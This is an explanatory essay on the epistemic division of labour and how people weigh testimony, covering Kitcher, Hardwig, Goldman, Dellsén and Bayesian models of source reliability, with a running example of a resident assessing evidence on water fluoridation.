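# The epistemic division of labour in public deliberation: why people judge claims by their sources

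## What is the epistemic division of labour?

The epistemic division of labour is the way a society splits up the work of acquiring and sharing knowledge. Some people find things out, others check the findings or pass them on, and everyone else takes much of the result on trust. Philosophers of science often call it the "division of cognitive labour". The topic belongs to social epistemology, the philosophical study of how people gain knowledge from and with one another. The division matters for politics because citizens in a democracy are asked to decide questions that few of them have studied.

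### One resident and the town's water

Many towns add fluoride to their drinking water to prevent tooth decay. Critics argue that high exposure may harm children's development. Charniak (2026) reported in *Two Rivers City Council votes 7-2 to end fluoride* that one Wisconsin city had decided to stop. In the weeks before such a vote, a resident might want to know whether fluoride, at the dose her town uses, does more good than harm, and she might resolve to take nobody's word for it.

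She could begin with the harms. *Protocol for Developing the Fluoride Human Health Toxicity Assessment* (Dishaw, Austin and colleagues, 2026) describes a new assessment of them that scientists at the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) are preparing. Their literature search found 268,093 studies, which software and specialists cut down to 671 studies of people that cover either dental fluorosis, a defect of the tooth enamel, or effects on the developing brain. Reading one a day would take the resident almost two years, and she would have to judge how well the researchers in each study measured exposure and whether something other than fluoride could explain the result.

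Some researchers measure fluoride in drinking water and others in urine, and an assessor has to convert both into daily intake, because people also swallow fluoride in food, tea and toothpaste. Drinking water accounts for an estimated 40 to 70 per cent of exposure in the United States. So the resident would need the fluoride concentration in her town's water, a figure for how much of it the town's children drink, and some idea of how much fluoride they get from other sources.

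She would also have to understand doses. The US Public Health Service recommends 0.7 milligrams per litre for towns that fluoridate, while the legal maximum, set in 1986, is 4. In 2024 the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, concluded with moderate confidence that fluoride exposure is associated with lower IQ in children, but found the relationship uncertain below 1.5 milligrams per litre. Whether the effect vanishes at 0.7 or only becomes too small to detect depends on the shape of the dose-response curve, and she would need a fair amount of statistics even to know what evidence would answer the question. The EPA's scientists have not yet published their own draft answer.

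All of this covers only harm, since the EPA assessment leaves out benefits by design. For benefits, she could turn to Cochrane, which compiles systematic reviews of medical evidence. Cochrane's *Water fluoridation less effective now than in past* describes a review of 157 studies. In the studies from 1975 or earlier, fluoridation spared each child an average of 2.1 decayed baby teeth. In the later studies, done when fluoride toothpaste was common, the figure was 0.24, and that estimate is uncertain enough that the true benefit may be zero. She would also have to keep up with new research. HealthDay's *Study Raises New Questions About Fluoride Exposure During Pregnancy* describes a study of more than 2,500 American children, in which researchers linked higher exposure before birth, from public drinking water, to lower scores on fluid cognition (roughly, reasoning about unfamiliar problems).

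No resident does all this. A resident is more likely to ask her dentist, listen to a neighbour who seems well informed, and look for a summary by people who have read the studies. One such summary, *Updated review* by Iheozor-Ejiofor, Walsh and colleagues, reduces the Cochrane evidence to three short key messages. The European Food Safety Authority also publishes a plain-language version of its findings, *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water*.

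This saves her two years, but her sources disagree. In February 2026 the American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry, in *Pediatric Dentists, Children's Health Advocates Sound Alarm* (2026), objected that the EPA's plan relied on discredited reports and threatened safe fluoridation; 140 other organisations shared its concern. Since the resident cannot judge the toxicology herself, she can ask who her sources are, what they are in a position to know, what they might want, and who agrees with them.

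Part of her question lies outside the science. Charniak reported that the Two Rivers council members who voted to end fluoridation said the city should not force it on residents. A toxicologist has no special authority on that question. The size of the benefit still matters, though, because compulsion is easier to defend if it protects two teeth per child than if it protects a quarter of a tooth.

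### The terms

The resident gets testimony from her dentist. Philosophers use the word for any case of learning something from what another person or organisation says or writes, in or out of court. A Cochrane summary and a neighbour's remark are both testimony.

She can assess testimony in two ways. First-order assessment means judging a claim by the evidence and arguments for it, as she would with the 671 studies. Second-order assessment means judging it by the competence, honesty and agreement of the people who make it. People often mix the two. If she notices that a leaflet contradicts itself, she has found a fault in its argument, and she will probably also think less of whoever wrote it. When she adopts a view because a source holds it, she defers to that source.

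Second-order assessment can go wrong because a source's credibility may not match its trustworthiness. Credibility is how believable a source seems to its audience, while trustworthiness is how reliable and honest it actually is. A fluent speaker at the council meeting may be believed without deserving it, and a careful scientist who mumbles may be doubted despite being reliable. The resident can observe credibility directly but has to infer trustworthiness.

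An expert is someone with the training to assess claims in a given field, and a novice is someone without it. Every expert is a novice in most fields. A paediatric dentist, for example, is an expert on enamel but, unless she has trained further, a novice on measuring children's IQ, which is the subject of much of the current argument about fluoride.

Journals, newsrooms and health agencies are institutional intermediaries between the people who produce claims and the public. They select, check or certify claims. In public deliberation, citizens exchange reasons before a collective decision, and many of those reasons are second-hand. A speaker who tells a council that fluoridation now saves a quarter of a tooth per child is both offering an argument and relaying testimony.

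### Three divisions that share a name

Writers use "division of labour" for at least three arrangements, and an argument about one of them may not carry over to the others.

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, studied how researchers in a field divide themselves among rival lines of work. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) begins with eighteenth-century chemistry, when Lavoisier's new theory displaced the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. Suppose an experiment one day in 1787 had moved the support for Lavoisier's theory from 0.49 to 0.51, and every chemist in Europe, being rational, had promptly changed sides. Each would have followed the evidence, but anyone in charge of chemistry as a whole would have wanted some of them to keep working on the phlogiston theory, in case the slightly weaker theory turned out to be true.

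Kitcher makes the point exact with a story about a molecule. N chemists want to find its structure and have two methods. The chance that a method succeeds with n people on it is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's ceiling (its chance of success with unlimited staff) and k measures how quickly extra people help. Method I has the higher ceiling, so p₁ is greater than p₂. If at most one method can work, the community does best by putting

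n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

people on method I and the rest on method II, as long as ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN. To put illustrative numbers in, take 100 chemists, ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, and k = 0.1. If everyone uses the better method, the community's chance of success is 0.60. If it splits almost evenly, with 53 or 54 people on the better method, the chance is 0.89. But a chemist who simply asks which method is better will choose method I, and so will all her colleagues.

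Chemists' desire for personal recognition can correct this. Suppose they care only about winning a prize, and everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Once method I is crowded, a chemist improves her odds by switching to method II. With the same numbers, the community settles at about two thirds on method I and one third on method II, and its chance of success is again about 0.89. This can fail when a method needs a critical mass of people before it yields anything, because nobody gains by switching to it alone. Kitcher notes that a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once may help in that case.

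The model is very idealised, as Kitcher grants, because real scientists do not know these probabilities. Michael Weisberg, in the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes how he and Ryan Muldoon criticised it, and offers an alternative in which scientists explore a landscape of research approaches whose value they discover only by trying them. But the basic lesson does not depend on the algebra. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of several such models, traces many of the benefits to differences among the researchers.

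A healthy field will therefore contain people working on unpopular ideas, so if the resident finds one scientist pursuing an unlikely hypothesis about fluoride, she has learned little about what the evidence supports. That scientist may even be working on the hypothesis without believing it.

The resident's position falls under another division of labour, between people who know and people who rely on them. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg wrote in "The Division of Epistemic Labor" (2011) that individuals depend on other members of their community to acquire knowledge, so the work behind one person's knowledge may be spread over several people. If the resident comes to know that fluoridation prevents a little decay, other people did the examinations and calculations that make her belief knowledge rather than a lucky guess. Unlike Kitcher's chemists, who can all judge both methods and could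 trade places, she and the toxicologist could not trade places. This inequality raises the question of whether she is entitled to her belief. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that relying on experts can be more rational than thinking for oneself.

The remaining division is between people who produce knowledge and people who transmit it. Researchers examined the teeth of 2,908 children in Britain and Australia, and reviewers pooled the results into an estimate of 0.24 teeth. In the key messages by Iheozor-Ejiofor and colleagues, this became "slightly less tooth decay". That summary is accurate, but readers cannot tell from it whether "slightly" means a quarter of a tooth or a whole one. Accounts of the risks differ too. A listener in Two Rivers learned from local radio that the recommended 0.7 milligrams is well below the level that would create a risk. Someone who reads Dishaw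 and colleagues learns that the evidence on IQ is uncertain below 1.5 milligrams and that a new assessment is under way. Both accounts come from competent people doing their jobs, but they would leave the resident with different degrees of confidence.

One person can fill several of these roles. Cochrane's reviewers, for example, rely on the researchers who examined the children, produce a new estimate, and then transmit it.

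### A weak claim and a strong one

The idea that people judge claims by their sources has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that everyone relies on sources for much of what they believe. Hardly anybody disputes this, and the fluoride case shows that even specialists do it. The EPA's own scientists accepted earlier assessors' conclusion that fluoride can, at some dose, harm enamel and brain development, and Dishaw and colleagues write that the agency will not repeat that work. Four public agencies, in California, Canada, Europe and Washington, derived their limits for dental fluorosis from a single study that one researcher published in 1942. If specialists with staff and a budget rely on sources, a resident who has only an evening to spend on the question will too. Psychologists take this reliance for granted. *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2008), a set of seven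 studies on how people come to sense who knows what, starts from the observation that adults use that sense to defer to the relevant experts.

The strong form holds that on most public questions most people judge the source instead of the content. The weak form does not imply this, because a person can rely on a source and still assess content. The resident may accept the figure of 0.24 teeth entirely on Cochrane's word, then ask for herself whether so small a benefit justifies treating everyone's water, or whether an argument about high doses applies to her town. She may also do neither and vote on a principle about compulsion, as the council majority did.

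So the strong form is a claim about proportions, and only evidence about actual people can support it. It would be false if people who heard good and bad arguments from the same speaker regularly told them apart and changed their minds accordingly. It would gain support if the same argument persuaded people under one name but not under another. Psychologists have run experiments of both kinds. The strong form can be true whether people judge sources well or badly. A resident who compares the training and interests of the EPA's scientists with those of the dentists is judging sources, and so is one who believes whichever side her party favours.

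## Why is it reasonable to believe what one cannot check?

A resident who accepts Cochrane's figure of 0.24 teeth on trust could not defend her belief against a determined sceptic. Philosophers in one tradition count this as a failing. Plato suggested that nobody gains knowledge merely by being told, and Kant made thinking for oneself one of his rules for avoiding error. Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that always following Kant's rule would make a person less rational, and philosophers still dispute how much of his argument works.

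### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig starts from beliefs he held without evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them.

Suppose that A has good evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim. Hardwig holds that B then has good reasons to believe it too. For example, A could be a Cochrane reviewer, B the resident, and the claim that fluoridation now spares each child about a quarter of a tooth. The resident's reasons for believing the claim are her grounds for thinking that the reviewer has carried out the inquiry that the question needs.

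Hardwig then makes B's position worse by degrees. B has not done the inquiry, lacks the training to do it, and may lack the talent to get the training. (Hardwig says he may never be able to verify relativity because of his "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus".) B cannot judge whether A's evidence is any good, and may not even understand what it is. B's belief can still be rational, because B's reasons for thinking that A knows the subject are about A and none of this takes them away.

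Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that most beliefs in any complex society are irrational, because its members have together found far more evidence relevant to each belief than one person can learn. Two centuries ago, a villager could judge her well by its taste and by whether her neighbours fell ill. On that view, her descendant, with 671 studies to read, would be irrational to believe almost anything about her water. The more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be, and Hardwig thinks no theory of rationality should imply that.

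Hardwig uses an example from physics to argue that even scientists must rely on claims they cannot check themselves. In 1983, 99 physicists published a short paper on charmed particles, which exist only for an instant. One of them, William Bugg, told Hardwig how they had worked. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data, after an equal amount of work on the equipment. Five groups in different places then examined millions of photographs and measured 300,000 promising events to isolate 47 that involved charm. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues had reached a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes in theory that their result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

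Hardwig reduces such cases to a chain of people who rely on what others know. A knows that m, and B knows that n. C knows that A knows m, and also knows that m implies o. D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and can see that n and o together imply p. E knows only that D knows p. Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for p. Hardwig thinks we can say either that D and E know p without having the evidence for it, or that the community knows p although no single member does, and he leaves the choice to the reader. If we say instead that nobody knows p, then much of modern science is not knowledge.

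Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. He grants that a talented person can escape dependence on any particular expert, but someone who tried to do so on every subject would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". If the resident asked other experts which expert is best, she would still be relying on experts. She could read up on fluoride and raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are good ones, so she may have to accept that an objection fails while it still looks sound to her. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, goes further and questions whether autonomy is the right name for the virtue of people who weigh testimony well.

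Hardwig allows two exceptions, and both matter a great deal for political questions. A novice may refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to her than to the expert's peers, who can test his arguments directly. And when the experts disagree and she cannot rank them, she must either suspend judgement or form a belief in a way Hardwig admits is not rational. A resident who hears dentists accuse the EPA of relying on discredited reports may be in that position. Hardwig's case is very strong for the lifespan of charmed particles but much weaker for a question before a town council, where someone with credentials will usually speak on each side.

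### Is an expert's word evidence?

Hardwig also makes the odd claim that when B believes p on the word of an expert, A, B's reasons are good ones but are not evidence for p. They are evidence only that A knows what he is talking about. Hardwig points out that the case for p gets no stronger when B learns of A's evidence, and that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who holds the evidence itself. He adds that if a second expert, C, has evidence against p, A's evidence counts against C's, but B's confidence in A adds nothing to it.

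This objection has some merit, since nobody examines another tooth when the resident reads a Cochrane summary. But Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replied that if B has good reason to think that A has good reason to believe p, that is itself evidence for p, at least for B.

Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, supports this reply with a proof. Let E be the fact that an expert has asserted p, and let K be the claim that the expert has strong evidence for p. In the sense that Moretti uses, X is evidence for Y if learning X should raise one's probability for Y. E is evidence for K, and K is evidence for p. This is not yet enough, because support does not always travel along a chain: that an animal is a penguin supports its being a bird, and that it is a bird supports its being able to fly. So Moretti needs a further condition, written here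 with ¬K for "not K":

Pr(p | E and K) ≥ Pr(p | K), and Pr(p | E and ¬K) ≥ Pr(p | ¬K).

The condition is that the expert's assertion must not lower the probability of p for someone who already knows whether the expert has strong evidence. The parallel condition fails for penguins, because a penguin is less likely to fly than a bird in general. Ordinary expert testimony in the natural sciences does meet the condition for experts, so Pr(p | E) > Pr(p).

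Suppose the resident thinks there is a probability of 0.3 that a toxicologist has strong evidence for p. She gives p a probability of 0.9 if he has it and 0.4 if he does not, so her overall probability for p is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. He then asserts p in his role as an expert, which raises her probability that he has strong evidence to 0.8. If his assertion affects her view of p in no other way, her probability for p rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. She should be more confident in p even though her only new evidence about fluoride is what she has learned about the toxicologist.

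Moretti leaves the social sciences out of the proof because making a claim in those fields can help make it true. If a leading economist announces that share prices are about to fall, they may fall because people heard the announcement.

Hardwig's thesis also fits badly with his own physics example, a difficulty that Moretti credits to Almassi. If testimony is never evidence, then experts who rely on other experts lack evidence for much of what they assert, and a novice who assumes that they have it will often be wrong. Moretti suggests that Hardwig could reply that he meant evidence for the community as a whole, since testimony moves information around a community without adding to its total stock. That is true, but it is a much smaller claim, and the expert's word is still evidence for a resident who is trying to decide what to believe.

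The dispute matters for the theory of knowledge because, if testimony is evidence, philosophers need not say that physicists know things without evidence, or that only communities know them. It also matters in practice. If testimony is evidence, the resident can give a source's word a lot or a little weight alongside everything else she has learned, which may outweigh it. The dispute matters less for whether her reliance is reasonable at all. Hardwig himself remarks that most of his conclusions need only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's.

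### What gives a hearer the right to believe a speaker?

Hardwig's formula assumes that B already has good reasons to trust A. Philosophers disagree about where such reasons come from and whether a hearer needs them.

Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that a listener needs positive grounds for thinking a speaker reliable before she may believe him. Those grounds must ultimately rest on her own perception, memory and inference, not on more testimony. Hume valued testimony, and called reasoning from it "even necessary to human life" (quoted in Gelfert (2018), *Testimony*), but he thought our trust in it should be based on experience. Elizabeth Fricker, a leading reductionist today, holds in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others* (2014) that someone with no strong opinion on a topic should accept another person's if, and only if, she has empirical grounds to believe that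 person is an expert on it. To give up a firm opinion of her own, she needs grounds to believe the other person is more expert than she is.

But people seem to have too few grounds of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes how the search for them can go in a circle. I confirm what Alice said by asking Bill, check Bill by asking Carly, and check Carly by asking Alice again. Small children have hardly any track record to go on, yet they learn from their parents. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems right to believe the answer.

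Reductionists can answer some of this. Fricker has suggested exempting young children, though Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks they may not need the exemption. A child who hears "cat" can often see the cat, and can see that the speaker sees it too, so her early experience may give her good evidence that people talk about what they are in a position to know. Goldman does not press the point, and it helps less with subjects that the hearer cannot observe. The resident can check some of what her dentist tells her about her own teeth, but she has never watched a Cochrane reviewer work, and nearly everything she knows about Cochrane's reliability comes from other people. Strict reductionism would leave her with very little basis for trusting the large, impersonal sources that public questions depend on.

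Anti-reductionists give the hearer a default right to believe what people tell her, which she loses only if she has reason to doubt it. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought that human nature inclines people to speak the truth and to believe what they hear, and he observed that even liars tell the truth most of the time. Freedman (2014), in *Testimony and Epistemic Risk*, summarises two modern versions. C. A. J. Coady argues that we cannot make sense of a community whose members' assertions are uncorrelated with the truth. Tyler Burge argues that hearers have the right because testimony comes from a rational source. Under his Acceptance Principle, a person may accept as true whatever others present to her as true if she understands it and has no stronger reasons against it. Burge thinks this right does not depend on experience.

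Richard Foley has another argument for default trust. Everyone trusts their own mind, though nobody can prove that it is reliable without relying on it. Other people have much the same faculties, so consistency requires some initial trust in them as well. Fricker rejects this argument. In her view, the best defence of trusting oneself is that one cannot have any beliefs otherwise. Nobody is forced in the same way to believe a given stranger, and finding out which strangers deserve belief requires assessing them.

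Critics of anti-reductionism also worry that it permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines a walker who sees aliens drop a notebook. It seems to be written in English and to report that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The walker has no reason to doubt the report, but she also has no reason to believe it, because she doesn't know whether aliens keep diaries, write fiction or use these words as people do. If anti-reductionism gives her a default right to believe the report, the theory is too permissive.

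For public questions, Goldman's objection is more damaging to the principle than the one about aliens. When two experts contradict each other, the novice has a default right to believe each of them, but she cannot believe both. The principle doesn't help her choose. She has to rely on what she can find out about the experts themselves, and Goldman goes on to look for tests that a novice could apply.

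Lackey's own view, often called dualism, places requirements on both hearer and speaker. The hearer needs positive reasons good enough to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker, and the speaker must actually be reliable. A child can perhaps meet the hearer's requirement, but the walker with the alien notebook cannot. Dualism implies that two residents can have equally good reasons for trusting their dentists, yet only one has justified beliefs, because the other's dentist is incompetent and nobody has noticed. Some people will dislike this consequence, but it seems right, because a hearer can sensibly rely on a credible source and still form an unjustified belief if the source is not trustworthy.

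Freedman suspects that the two main camps disagree less than they appear to, because they use examples with different stakes. Being told something seems enough when the stakes are low, but it seems natural to want more evidence when they are high. Freedman concludes that the evidence a hearer needs rises with the risk she takes in believing. On this account, a casual reader may accept a remark about fluoride without further evidence, while a parent about to mix a baby's formula with tap water should look more closely at who made the remark.

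### Trust and prediction

The discussion so far has treated a speaker as an instrument, like a thermometer, whose accuracy the hearer estimates. Some philosophers think this leaves out what is special about being told something.

*Testimony and Trust* (Faulkner 2020) distinguishes two senses of trust. A man who arrives at work without his keys may trust that a colleague will be there to let him in, because she always comes in early. This is a prediction, and if she is ill that day he will be disappointed but can hardly feel betrayed. Trusting a person, by contrast, involves expecting something of her. Suppose someone tells him the answer to a question and he believes her, but he later learns that she made a wild guess that happened to be right. His belief is true and he has suffered no harm, but he may still feel that she let him down.

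Richard Moran, whose explanation Faulkner builds on, holds that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its being true. Moran borrows a contrast from the philosopher Paul Grice. A photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X is evidence for Mr X no matter who left it lying about, but a drawing of the same scene can inform him only if he sees that the artist means to tell him something and takes that as a reason to believe it. On this view, testimony gives the hearer the speaker's assurance as well as any evidence it provides.

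Liars give assurances too. Lackey also raises the case of an eavesdropper who overhears a remark meant for someone else. If both listeners know equally much about the speaker, the eavesdropper's belief seems no worse than the other's, although nobody assured her of anything. Faulkner replies that a hearer can have both kinds of reason and may rest her belief on the assurance even when the evidence alone would be enough. This does not quite answer the eavesdropper case. An assurance may make a speaker more careful, but then it works as evidence, which the eavesdropper can use too. The assurance clearly gives its recipient a right to hold the speaker to account, which a thermometer reading does not. If a health agency wrongly tells residents that their water is safe, they can demand an explanation.

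Hardwig himself later put more weight on trust. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he argued that researchers on a large project often cannot know whether their colleagues are honest and careful. He thought self-interest would not guarantee that they are, because cheats escape detection too often and the same people deal with each other too rarely. He also thought the formal safeguards against fraud were inadequate. He concluded that a scientific community "has no alternative to trust, including trust in the character of ..."

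Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, points out that this is hard to reconcile with the 1985 formula. If B already has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, it is not clear what trust adds. Kappel therefore takes the harder case, in which B lacks adequate evidence about A, and treats trust as a disposition to accept what A says on some subject without first forming the belief that A is reliable. He argues that such trust can still produce knowledge if A is in fact competent and sincere, B tends to trust only sources of that sort, and B would stop trusting A after seeing strong signs that A is unreliable.

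Kappel adds that B need not do the picking out personally. A resident who trusts whoever practises as a dentist in her town may be trusting selectively without knowing it, if a licensing board keeps impostors out. The quality of her belief then depends partly on a board she may never have heard of. If the board stopped doing its work, she would go on trusting dentists as before, but no longer selectively. Other philosophers, including Goldman, think Hardwig underrated how much evidence people have about one another's reliability. To the extent that they are right, the quality of people's beliefs depends less on such arrangements.

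### What checking is worth to a voter

Hardwig's arguments concern what a person may reasonably believe. The economist Anthony Downs, in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), explained why a citizen might not check even what she could, an idea known as rational ignorance. Acquiring information takes time, and a voter gains almost nothing from it because one vote hardly ever decides an election.

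Checking a claim before a vote is worth a voter's time only if d × g × V exceeds the value of that time, where d is the chance that her vote decides the result, g is the amount by which checking raises her chance of voting for the better option, and V is what the better option is worth to her. Imagine a referendum on fluoride with 10,000 other voters, each of whom independently has a 52 per cent chance of voting yes. The chance that they tie, so that her vote decides the result, is about 1 in 376,000. If the better option is worth $1,000 to her, and checking would raise her chance of voting for it from 60 to 90 per cent, the expected return on checking is less than a tenth of a cent. If each of the others is equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance of a tie rises to about 1 in 125 and the expected return to about $2.40, which is still too little to justify two years of reading.

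If she also cares about the $1,000 at stake for each of the other 10,000 voters, the return rises to about $8 in the first case and $24,000 in the second, so a public-spirited voter in a very close race may have good reason to study. People have much better reason to check claims that guide their private decisions than claims that guide their votes. When she chooses what water to use for her own baby's formula, nobody can outvote her, so d is 1 and, with the original figures, the return is $300.

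Downs expected citizens to save effort by taking information, and even conclusions, from newspapers, parties, interest groups and better-informed acquaintances. His theory therefore explains why voters rely on sources without supposing that they are stupid or lazy, but it does not show that they rely on good ones. Comparing the record of the EPA's scientists with that of the dentists also takes evenings, and in the 52 per cent case it too earns less than a tenth of a cent. A voter who decides that reading the studies is not worth her time may decide the same about investigating the people who summarise them, and may settle for whichever source is nearest, most agreeable or on her side. Hardwig's B had good reasons to believe that A knew the subject, whereas a voter who follows Downs's arithmetic might defer to Cochrane to save herself an evening, and could defer to a quack for the same reason.

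## How much should a source's word change one's mind?

Moretti proved that an expert's word can be evidence, but did not show how strong that evidence is. Philosophers and psychologists usually work out its strength with Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that gives the confidence a person should have in a claim after learning something new. They treat confidence as a probability, and they call someone who revises their confidence by this rule a Bayesian.

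### The likelihood ratio

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the listener's odds before she hears the report, and the posterior odds are her odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would make this report if the claim were true, divided by the probability that he would make it if the claim were false.

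Suppose the resident gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that fluoride, at her town's dose, measurably lowers children's IQ. A toxicologist tells her that it does. He affirms 90 per cent of true claims like this one and 10 per cent of false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Her odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of about 0.69. She should be less than 90 per cent sure, even though he is right nine times in ten, because she began with doubts. Out of 100 claims that she finds equally doubtful, he affirms 18 of the 20 true ones and 8 of the 80 false ones, so he is right about 18 of the 26 claims he affirms.

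The ratio depends as much on how the source responds to false claims as on how he responds to true ones. An alarmist who warns of harm in 90 per cent of cases where it is real and 90 per cent where it is not has a ratio of 1, so his warning should leave her probability at 0.2. A cautious agency might warn in only 30 per cent of cases where the harm is real and 1 per cent where it is not. It misses most harms, but its warning has a ratio of 30 and would raise her probability to 0.88. If the agency looked into the matter and gave no warning, her probability should fall only to about 0.15.

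### When a second source adds something

If another toxicologist of the same quality agrees with the first, the resident multiplies her odds by 9 again, which raises them to 20.25 and her probability to about 0.95. This assumes that the two reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once we fix whether the claim is true, one report does not change the probability of the other. The reports are still related. Before either toxicologist speaks, the chance that the second will say "true" is 0.26. After the first says "true", that chance rises to 0.65, because the claim now looks more likely and both toxicologists tend to be right about such things.

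If the second toxicologist merely repeats the first, the resident should stay at 0.69. Goldman proved a more general result. Let H be the claim, X the fact that a leader believes it, and Y the fact that a follower believes it. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The left-hand factor is the weight of the leader's belief on its own. The right-hand factor compares how often the follower agrees when the leader is right with how often he agrees when the leader is wrong. A blind follower, such as a disciple who believes exactly what his guru believes, always agrees. The factor is then 1/1, so he adds nothing even though he is as reliable as the leader. A follower who agrees 80 per cent of the time whether the leader is right or wrong also adds nothing, because 0.8/0.8 is 1, and the same holds at 40 per cent. To add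 something, he must be more likely to agree when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. If he endorses 90 per cent of the leader's correct views and 60 per cent of the mistaken ones, the factor is 1.5, and the resident's confidence can rise from 0.69 to 0.77.

This greatly affects how much weight she should give a long list of supporters. For example, 140 organisations shared the American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry's objection to the EPA's plan. If each had examined the plan independently, and its support had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, together they would multiply her odds that the objection is sound by more than 600,000. If each would have backed whatever the Academy wrote, their support would leave her odds unchanged.

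Goldman describes two ways a source that relies on another can still add evidence. The dependent source may reach its view by a separate route, as a second eyewitness or experimenter does. Or it may start from the other source's reasons, look for objections the other never considered, and agree only after answering them. The agreement of the four agencies that relied on the 1942 fluorosis study counts as about one source's word if they merely copied its figure, but for more if each looked for faults in the study that would have led it to reject the figure.

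John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts may assume there is none, and so may judge a claim by how many experts support it. Goldman thought this a poor assumption, because people in the same field often share teachers and leading figures even when they have never influenced each other. He seems right about experts, since shared training is part of what makes them experts. When experts disagree, the larger camp is therefore not necessarily the more credible one. Three scientists who work independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 27, so they outweigh a leader with a ratio of 9, however many disciples he has.

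### Why experts should think for themselves

If copied agreement is such weak evidence, experts who copy each other serve the public badly. Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* gives a proof of this. He calls an expert autonomous about a claim to the extent that other experts' opinions do not directly influence her own. She may still read their data and arguments, as long as she judges them for herself.

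Dellsén measures a group's dependence by dividing the probability that all its members accept a claim by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. He then compares a more autonomous group with a less autonomous one, assuming that each expert is as likely to accept the claim as her counterpart in the other group, and that the two groups are equally likely to agree on the claim if it is true. Under these assumptions, agreement in the more autonomous group makes the claim more probable than agreement in the less autonomous one does.

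Agreement between two experts can be stronger evidence when they are more autonomous, even if neither is individually more reliable. For example, two pairs of experts might assess the same 1,000 hypotheses, half of them true, with every expert accepting 425 true ones and 75 false ones. In each pair, both experts accept 400 of the same true hypotheses. The less autonomous pair share all their mistakes, so they also agree on 75 false hypotheses, and 84 per cent of the hypotheses they both accept are true. The more autonomous pair make mostly different mistakes and agree on only 25 false hypotheses, so 94 per cent of the hypotheses they both accept are true.

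The result depends heavily on the condition that both groups agree equally often on truths, which will often fail because people who think separately also miss different truths. Dellsén shows that the result still holds if the gap in dependence is large enough to make up for this. In the example, two experts who worked completely independently would agree on about 361 true hypotheses and 11 false ones. Their agreement would be right 97 per cent of the time, but the public would lack a consensus on 39 truths that the copying pair could have given it. Dellsén accepts that autonomy may make consensus rarer or slower, and he does not try to say when this drawback is too great. A health agency in an epidemic might reasonably think that it is.

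Dellsén's ideal that experts should ignore one another's opinions applies to what they put forward as experts, not to their private beliefs. This is his answer to the objection that a colleague's opinion is evidence, which a rational person does not throw away. He gives the example of a doctor asked for a second opinion. The patient wants to know what this doctor makes of the symptoms and test results, so the doctor sets the earlier diagnosis aside when she reports, even if it affects what she privately believes. Experts owe this to the people who will rely on them, and it mostly benefits laypeople and experts in other fields, such as an astrophysicist who has to use results from particle physics.

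### When the listener does not know how reliable the source is

So far the resident has known how often her toxicologist is right. Usually she would have to guess, and then she can use a report to judge how reliable the source is as well as whether the claim is true.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, built a simple model of this for scientific instruments, and philosophers have since applied it to testimony. A source is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or a randomiser whose reports have nothing to do with the truth. A randomiser affirms the claim with probability a. The listener gives the claim a prior probability of h. A reliable source affirms it only if it is true, so the probability that the source is reliable and affirms the claim is rh. The probability that the source is a randomiser and affirms it is (1 − r)a.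 Once the source has affirmed the claim, the probability that it is reliable is therefore

rh / (rh + (1 − r)a).

Suppose a stranger at the council meeting says that fluoride at the town's dose lowers children's IQ. Two residents each give him an even chance of being reliable, and a is 0.5. One resident doubts the harm and starts with h = 0.2. The stranger's claim lowers her estimate of the chance that he is reliable from 0.5 to about 0.29. The other resident is already worried and starts with h = 0.8, so the same claim raises his estimate to about 0.62.

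Both listeners also become more confident in the claim. The sceptic goes from 0.2 to 0.43 and the worried resident from 0.8 to 0.92, so they are closer on fluoride than before. But suppose the stranger then makes a claim about another chemical, on which both residents are at 0.5. If they carry over their new estimates of his reliability, the sceptic goes to 0.64 and the worried resident to 0.81. They now disagree about a question on which they had agreed, because they started with different views about fluoride.

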